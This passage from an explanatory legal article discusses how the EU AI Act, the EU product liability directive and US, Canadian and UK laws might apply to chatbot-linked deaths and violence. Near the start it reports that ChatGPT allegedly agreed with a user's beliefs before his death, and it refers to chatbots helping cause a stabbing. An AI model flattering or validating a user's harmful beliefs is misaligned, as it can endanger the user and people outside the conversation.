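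Her estate might still struggle to show that the ban applied. A regulator would have to find that ChatGPT's agreement was a manipulative technique and that it had impaired her son's ability to make an informed decision. OpenAI could answer that the chatbot only agreed with what he already believed. But the ban covers effects as well as intentions, so a regulator would not need to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted him deceived.

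The AI Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths that a model directly or indirectly led to. These reports go to AI regulators after the harm, so they could help prevent later cases but don't warn the person in danger.

The new product liability directive may be more useful to victims. It covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Any individual who is harmed can claim compensation, even if they never used the product. National courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

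One provision prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability on the ground that a third party's act also contributed to the damage. If a court found that a chatbot's defective design had helped cause a stabbing, the company could not reduce what it owed the victim by arguing that the attacker made his own choice. The victim would still have to prove that the design was defective and helped cause the injury, with the help of a presumption where one applied.

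According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books. A provider could argue that a chatbot's reply is also information. The victim could answer that the defect lies in the software that generates such replies. Courts will also have to decide how the start date applies to a model released before it and updated afterwards.

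### Who protects people outside the conversation

| Law or bill | Status | Does it address violence against others? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | No specific duty |
| New York companion law | In force | No specific duty |
| US GUARD Act | Introduced in 2025 | Would penalise encouragement of imminent violence |
| US AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025 | Through product liability suits |
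| Canada's Bill C-34 | Introduced in 2026 | Would require disclosure of criteria for alerting police |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force; covers some chatbots | Through duties on illegal content |
| EU AI Act | Ban on manipulation in force | Bans manipulation that significantly harms others |
| EU product liability directive | For products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Through compensation claims |

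American laws on companion chatbots focus on self-harm and minors, with some protections for all users. European rules also protect people outside the conversation, though mostly through general bans or compensation after an injury. The closest thing to a duty to report a threat is the EU rule for hosting services described earlier, and it is unsettled whether that rule covers chatbots.

Self-harm is easier to legislate for in one respect, because the person at risk is the user. A law can require the chatbot to show a crisis number without identifying anyone or telling the police. To protect someone outside the conversation, a provider may have to identify that person, decide whether the threat is real, and disclose what a user wrote in private. Legislators in New York and California considered rules on violence towards others that would not have required these steps, but neither state enacted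 them. For now, Doe and the Tumbler Ridge families depend on judges applying negligence and product law that predates chatbots.
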